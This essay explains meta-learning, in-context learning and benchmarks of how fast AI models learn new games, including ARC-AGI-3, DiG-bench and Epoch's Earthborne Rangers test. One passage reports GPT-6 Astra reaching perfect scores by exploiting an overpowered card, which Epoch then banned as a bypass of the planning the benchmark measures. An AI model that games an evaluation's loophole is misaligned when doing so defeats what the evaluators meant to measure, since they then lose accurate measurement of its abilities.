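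The researchers trained a separate agent on each kind of board for two million episodes, using a recurrent network like the one in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They also had 800 people play 24 boards each without training.

On average, people did better on the boards that followed a rule, and the agents did better on the control boards. People beat the agents on rule-based boards for seven of the eight rules, but lost to them on control boards for seven of the eight. On one half-finished symmetrical board, the agent preferred a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red. Agents with three other network designs showed the same overall pattern.

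Some agents trained only on rule-based boards even did better on control boards, which they had never seen, than on new boards that followed the rule they were trained on. The researchers considered the control boards outside the training distribution, but what the agents had learned seems to have applied well to them. A designer who tests a meta-learner on new examples of a rule may therefore see good scores without knowing which other tasks the agent can handle.

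The split between people and agents was not complete. People did no better on the symmetry boards than on their controls, and the agents did better on real rectangles and crosses than on the control versions. People also had a lifetime of experience with shapes like these. A neural network produced the control boards, so their patterns may be especially easy for neural networks to learn.

### The challenge from ordinary pretraining

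A simpler alternative to meta-learning is to train one network on all the training tasks together and then fine-tune it on a new task. On image classification, *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) found that this baseline was competitive with leading meta-learning methods when the network was deep enough. When the new classes came from a different kind of image than the training classes, the baseline compared favourably with every meta-learning method in the study. However, Raghu and colleagues found features from ordinary classification to be clearly worse than MAML's, so the result depends on the network and on how the new classes are learned.

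Mandi and colleagues made the same comparison for reinforcement learning. They tested RL², PEARL and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) against pretraining on many tasks followed by fine-tuning.

In CoinRun, the agents trained for 100 million steps on up to 10,000 levels and then got two million steps on each of 20 new levels. Fine-tuning learned the new levels fastest and reached the highest scores. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve. On new RLBench tasks, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or starting from scratch. On five new Atari games, with 100,000 steps for each, an agent starting from random weights was competitive with all the pretrained agents. Atari games may have too little in common for either kind of pretraining to help, but the agents also trained on only ten games, which is very few.

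The study's budget of two million steps favors fine-tuning, because RL² and PEARL are meant to adapt within a few episodes without changing their weights. But fine-tuning was also ahead early on. It has another advantage outside the task distribution that does not depend on the budget, since it can change any part of the network, while a learner with fixed weights can only do what its training prepared it to do.

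Supporters of meta-learning have responded with improved methods. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) uses a simplified form of MAML to find starting weights that are easy to fine-tune on unfamiliar images. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) reports that fine-tuning had done better than meta-learning on images from a new domain, but that meta-learning with an added module consistently beats it there. In Yin and colleagues' test with rotated objects, fine-tuning had an error of 7.33, more than three times that of MAML with the penalty. Joint training prepares a network poorly for that test because it doesn't teach the network to look up the standard position in the support set.

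Later work on imitation mostly favoured the simpler methods. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) gave simulated walking robots between 1 and 50 examples to imitate. It concluded that fine-tuning may be more practical when there are many examples, because it avoids resource-intensive meta-training. Pretraining on several tasks together did better than meta-learning on the same kind of data.

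Meta-learning has the clearest advantage when there are very few examples and the new tasks resemble the training tasks. When the tasks are unfamiliar and more data is available, fine-tuning is at least as good and much simpler. Combining the two also works, as the 57% success rate on new ML10 tasks shows.

### When meta-training pays for itself

Suppose that meta-training takes a billion samples and cuts the cost of each new task from a million samples to a thousand. Each task then saves 999,000 samples, so meta-training pays for itself after

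1,000,000,000 / 999,000 ≈ 1,001 tasks

Making the learner even faster would hardly change the break-even point. If it needed one sample per task instead of a thousand, it would still take about 1,000 tasks to break even. The share of new tasks it can handle matters more. If it saves nothing on nine tasks out of ten because they fall outside its training distribution, it needs about 10,010 tasks to break even.

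Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder to win. Suppose that ordinary pretraining takes 100 million samples and leaves 10,000 for each new task. The total number of samples is then:

| New tasks | Each from scratch | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 101 million | 1 billion |
| 1,001 | 1 billion | 110 million | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
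| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 10.1 billion | 2 billion |

With these numbers, meta-learning overtakes training from scratch after a thousand tasks but needs 100,000 to catch up with fine-tuning. The calculation treats all samples as equally hard to collect, which they often are not. If meta-training happens in a fast simulator and the new tasks are on a physical robot, a billion simulated steps may be easier to collect than the first million real ones, and meta-training can be worthwhile from the first task.

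Patel extends this reasoning in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, because they could work on only one project at a time. An AI model that learns this inefficiently can still be worth training, because its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, low sample efficiency does not prevent the automation of common tasks, and AI companies' revenue suggests that these tasks are worth a great deal.

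The argument holds only for tasks that developers can prepare for. Patel raises this objection himself and says that how much it matters differs from job to job. Some work is so predictable that machines took it over long before modern AI, while other work often involves problems far from anything in the training data. Patel puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Some information also does not exist until the task begins. Training on a billion other patients cannot reveal how one patient will respond to a drug, so the number of samples needed from that patient still matters.

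### Whether a broader range of tasks is enough

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied tasks, and there is good evidence that this helps. AdA did better with a larger pool of tasks, and in CoinRun, fine-tuned agents did better on new levels after training on more levels. A bandit learner trained on every combination of payout rates would get stuck on the 60% arm less often.

The training tasks also have to vary in the same ways as the new tasks. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, always with a reward for walking forwards. The ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent could handle new bodies, but it did not adapt when the reward was for crouching or walking backwards. A lack of the right variety may also explain why MAML gained nothing from training on 45 kinds of task in Meta-World instead of 10, since 45 is still a small sample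 of the things a robot arm can do.

A learner with a broader prior also needs more samples to work out which task it faces. If it starts with the information that one of two arms pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, a single win raises the probability that the winning arm is better to 90%. If it starts with every payout rate equally likely for each arm, the same win raises that probability to only 67%. Telling apart a million equally likely tasks takes at least 20 pass-or-fail results, compared with at least one for two tasks. Richer feedback reduces the number of results needed, and a learner often does not need to identify the task exactly, but a broader prior still leaves more to find out.

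Training on a broader range of tasks can therefore solve the problem in a field where developers can list or generate nearly all the tasks that will come up. In other fields, it increases the number of tasks the learner can handle but doesn't change what happens on tasks outside that range. A learner that has to handle such tasks needs a way to detect that its assumptions have failed, and a slower learning method to fall back on.

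## How quickly language models learn an unfamiliar task

Large language models have trained on a wider range of material than the meta-learners described so far, so they are a good test of how much a broad task distribution can improve sample efficiency. They can learn a task from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning, even if their developers trained them only to predict text.

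### How predicting text produces a learner

Suppose a web page lists words from an invented language with their English translations, and every plural ends in "-ka". A model that predicts the page one token at a time has no way to know the first few plurals. But if it can work out the ending from those, it will predict the rest of the page better. Training on the page minimises

loss = −[ ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}) ]

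where x₁ to x_n are the page's tokens. Each page therefore works like a small task, with the earlier tokens as the support set and the next token as the query. The weight updates are the outer loop, and they favour weights that make good use of earlier text. The inner loop is the computation that turns the earlier text into a prediction. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in these terms in 2020, when they showed that it could pick up simple tasks from a few examples.

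Ordinary text works well as a task distribution for meta-learning, although nobody designed it for that. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained small transformers on sequences of Omniglot characters and their labels. The networks learned to use the examples in their input when characters tended to recur within a sequence and many characters were rare. When there were only a few common characters, the networks memorised the labels in their weights instead. Text has both properties that favour learning from the input. For example, a surname may appear 20 times in one article and in almost no others.

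### Inferring a new rule or retrieving a known one

Examples can help a model recognise which familiar task to do, or they can teach it a new rule. Early evidence pointed to recognition. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, and found that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy.

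A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google swapped the labels, so that every positive review in the examples was marked "negative". The swap had little effect on small models' answers, while the largest models usually gave the swapped labels.

The two results are compatible if a model weighs the examples against a prior. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the labels are swapped, and each example is nine times as likely under swapped labels as under normal ones. The probability of a swap is then 45% after two examples, 88% after three and 98.5% after four. A model that starts with a probability of zero will never follow the swapped labels, however many examples it sees.

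Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to infer a hidden linear formula from noisy examples. After training on a small number of formulas, a network treated every new formula as one of those. Above a certain number of training formulas, it switched to something close to a general statistical method and could handle formulas it had never seen. The same kind of training can therefore lead a network either to retrieve a formula from its training or to infer a new one, depending on how varied the training is.

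In 2024, Google prompted its Gemini 1.5 model with a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences in the book and little from its explanations of grammar.

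### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the researchers chose the examples, but in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which Schema and Rodionov's agents played, the model has to collect its own evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the set of 135 games in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out both the rules and the goal. It can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

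According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers used only ideas that people grasp early in life, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit, and avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy. Later levels combine the rules the player has learned, and random play should solve them less than once in 10,000 attempts. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private and deliberately different.

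Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, usually for less than ten minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle player among those who completed it. A model's score for a level is

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores 1%. At 20 actions it would score 25%. On the official leaderboard, a run stops once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so in practice any completed level scores at least 4% and the 100-action attempt would score nothing.

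Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that completed the first level as efficiently as people, took twice as many actions on the next two and then got stuck would score

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

so a low score can hide a fair amount of learning. On the other hand, finishing only the first level of every such game at human efficiency would give 6.7%. The best frontier model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

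An ordinary person would score below 100%, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The scores rose quickly over the summer and autumn. In the standard set-up, a model sees each new screen along with the notes it chose to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses its developer's own method for compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

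| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

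Most of these figures come from ARC Prize. Its *Results* gives one score per model, which appears to be the adapted set-up score for recent models. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower figure of 79% for Fable 5.2.

GPT-6 Astra's action counts are the clearest evidence about sample efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines even after machines could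 finish the games.

The 99.9% run also cost far more per game, at roughly $340 (about $18,800 for 55 games), while the human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. As with world models, extra computation replaced extra samples.

### How much depends on the set-up

Keeping a model's reasoning between moves raised scores substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and turning on compaction.

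This kind of help seems fair in a comparison with people, who also remember why they made their last move. It contains no information about the games and works for other long tasks. The standard set-up measures only how well a model does when all it can keep is its own notes.

The foundation tested a set-up from Duke University that was tailored to particular games and let Claude Opus 4.6 search its past moves with code. The set-up raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen did not carry over to games they had not seen.

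The contrast is just as sharp for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43%, while Rodionov's agents, which used the same model and could write code, scored between 51% and 75% on the easier public games.

### Whether models had trained on similar games

A developer can also prepare a model by generating thousands of similar games and training on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers used in the benchmark's files, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

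The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning. The article also cites results on a private set of Witness puzzles, which suggest that some of the gain may have come from training on similar games.

Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, but the models could still have trained on similar games. If that is how they improved, they resemble AdA, the DeepMind agent that learned new tasks in a simulated 3D world after training on billions of others. They would still learn new games of this kind quickly, but their scores would be weaker evidence of how quickly they learn other kinds of tasks.

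*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent entered in the foundation's 2026 competition. The agent is built on an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU without internet access. It tries a short batch of actions, then records what it has learned in files, as confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

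### The same kind of puzzle in text

Some of the early gap between people and models may have come from presenting the games as pictures. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) introduces 70 games that appear as short strings of text, often a single line. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up their limited steps.

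At least one person beat each of the 70 games on the first attempt. The best model in the main test, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. On levels that both people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people took an average of 49 steps and Gemini took 46, which is not a significant difference. But this comparison leaves out the levels where Gemini never worked out the rules, and Gemini beat only 18 of the 70 games.

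Gemini beat 69 of the 70 games when the researchers gave it a short description of the rules of each one. It could follow almost any of the rules but often failed to discover them, so its main weakness was experimenting and drawing conclusions. The description also included the goal, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's difficulty came from finding the rules and how much from finding the goal.

Battleday and colleagues also recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark in March, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps a level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same, at 24 and 23.

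This suggests that much of the original human advantage came from seeing and reasoning about space. The test is rough, because five games is a small sample and some of the spatial logic had no equivalent in text. The foundation thinks models could read the screens well enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game with Duke's software. The two findings are consistent if the software spared the model some of the work of tracking objects across a large grid.

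Models have since improved on DiG-bench too, as GPT-6 Astra's results with Schema showed.

### Practising the same board game

Most of these puzzle games take minutes, whereas a person in a new job improves over weeks. A separate benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests for something closer to that slower improvement. Models repeatedly played the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. The model can write notes during and between playthroughs, and only the last playthroughs count.

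Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20.

Poor tactics were part of the reason. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play lost 3.5 cards a round. The models also explored too little. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but each model used the same type of deck in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another.

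Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player. It added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes were only part of the models' problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### The human baseline and the banned card

The expert in the July study was a single player recalling a recent game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better comparison, in which 15 people with varying experience played the game using a text interface much like the models'. They had up to ten playthroughs and earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

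In September, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median person and sometimes equalled the best person. Epoch AI's October update by Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reports that the model got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Other models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to test.

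The ban makes sense for measuring broad skill at the game, but finding the card was a form of learning, and the best human player had relied on the card too. Epoch checked several other leading models and found that the ban did not significantly change their scores.

### What the auditors found, and the gains by October

A model may score well after ten playthroughs only because it played well from the start, so Epoch also ran each model with only two playthroughs, both of which counted. The learning score is the model's best result after practice minus its best result without practice. If a model reaches 12 objectives in the last two of ten playthroughs and 9 when it has only two, its learning score is 3.

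Epoch had hired Generality Labs, an outside auditor, to examine the benchmark in July. The auditors praised the game as a test but thought the set-up limited how well the models could learn. A model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and compaction summaries. The notes often contained contradictions that the model never corrected, or filled up with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them more playthroughs.

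Epoch mostly declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It did try 18 playthroughs, which cost much more and made little difference. It accepts that models could probably learn more than the benchmark shows.

At the time of the audit, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had scores of 2 to 3. The finding that models do not improve with practice was out of date within about three months.

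A comparison with people is harder because they can't forget the game and start again. Epoch subtracts each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. This may exaggerate human learning, because people knew that their early playthroughs didn't count. However, Epoch saw no sign that anyone had wasted them.

### Learning speed on longer tasks

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures improvement on work that is less like a game. Its 134 tasks would take an expert an average of 57 hours each, and they provide feedback while an agent works so the agent can improve during a single run.

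Across these tasks, average performance followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. A simple example is

score = 1 / (1 + t₀ / t)

where t is the time spent on the task and t₀ is the time needed to reach half the maximum. If t₀ is 10 hours, the agent scores 9% after one hour, 50% after 10 and 91% after 100. Each further gain near the top takes much more experience than the last. The measured curves fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.998, although averaging over many tasks can hide sudden jumps on individual ones.

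Seed, the AI research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, also found that learning speed doubled about every three months across generations of frontier models. If that continued for a year, new models would learn about 16 times as fast as those at the start of the year. The measure compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how close they are to learning as fast as people.

### What notes and summaries lose

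All of this learning takes place in the model's input or in files. A new session starts with the same weights as before, so the model can use the old lessons only if they are in its input again. People also rely on notes, but a person who has played a game ten times doesn't have to reread the rules before playing again.

The input has a limited length, so long tasks require compaction. In Epoch's tests, models compacted their history several times in each playthrough. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that the detail survives 20 compactions is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Saving the detail to a file avoids this gradual loss, but the model has to identify it as worth saving and look it up later.

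A longer history isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when Epoch compacted its history into a summary at 250,000 tokens rather than when the input was nearly full. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Summaries can remove distractions as well as useful details, and models differ in how well they handle a long input.

Notes also work better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. It is easy to write down that the red door needs two keys, but a skilled player's sense of which card to play may depend on hundreds of small judgements that are hard to put into words. The weak effect of Epoch's first strategy guide is consistent with this.

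### Why changing the weights causes forgetting

Changing the weights makes learning last, but it can damage what the network learned earlier. In a simple example, a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. The first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and training sets the weights to (1, 0). The second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). The network outputs 1 for this input, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). This solves the second task, but the output for the first falls from 1 to 0.5.

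Weights of (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but training on the second task alone didn't find them, because that task's loss contains no information about the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is to keep old examples and mix them with the new ones. Alternating between the two tasks would bring the weights to (1, −1). For a language model, this means training again on a sample of old data, so each new task takes more computation to learn. Another remedy, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The first task depends only on w₁, so with a strong penalty on changing w₁, training on the second task would mainly change w₂, again giving (1, −1). In a large network, most weights matter a little for many tasks, so deciding which ones to protect is much harder.

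### The case for learning all the time

Today's developers mostly avoid the problem by training a model, fixing its weights and releasing it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that this approach has a basic limit. Their "big world hypothesis" is that, for many problems, the world is far more complex than any agent acting in it. The agent can't store the right action for every situation, so it has to approximate. It should use its limited capacity for the situations it currently faces, and keep adjusting as those change.

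Suppose a learner can store only one number and has to predict a quantity that is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 0, which has an average squared error of 1. A learner that moves its prediction halfway towards each new observation makes an error of 2 just after a change, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. Its squared errors add up to about 5.3 per 100 steps, so by continuing to learn it gets an average squared error of 0.053, almost 19 times lower than that of the best fixed prediction.

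Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers may not remove the need for this, because the world contains other agents that also grow more complex. Better sensors would also give an agent more information to deal with.

The argument depends on the learner's limits, because a learner in this example that could store two numbers and tell which period it was in could predict perfectly without further learning. Large language models can store a great deal, and they can use their input to track changes without updating their weights. Continual learning matters most when the new information is too long to fit in the input and too specific for the developer to have included in training, such as the habits and history of one company.

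### Moving what a model has learned into its weights

Some systems already use test-time training, in which they make variations of a puzzle's few examples, such as rotated or recoloured copies, and train their weights on them before answering. The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, used this method on a model with four billion weights and scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve these puzzles without training, and that at least two testers solved each one. The changed weights are used only for the current puzzle, so this is another way to learn a task quickly.

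Frieder's system takes the more common route to lasting change, which is to train the model's weights. It records every token its agents produce, along with the probability the model gave it, as data for distillation and reinforcement learning. One of the final entries for each set of puzzles used weights trained by reinforcement learning. The model can improve at this kind of puzzle in general, but only when someone runs another round of training.

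In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a method that transfers in-context learning to the weights more directly. In this form of on-policy distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has a demonstration of the new skill in its input. Because the student trains on its own attempts, its weights need to change less than if it copied text in an unfamiliar style.

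Shenfeld and colleagues reported higher accuracy on new skills and much less forgetting than with ordinary training on demonstrations. A single model could also learn several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the teacher is limited by the model's in-context learning, so the method can preserve only skills that the model has picked up from its input.
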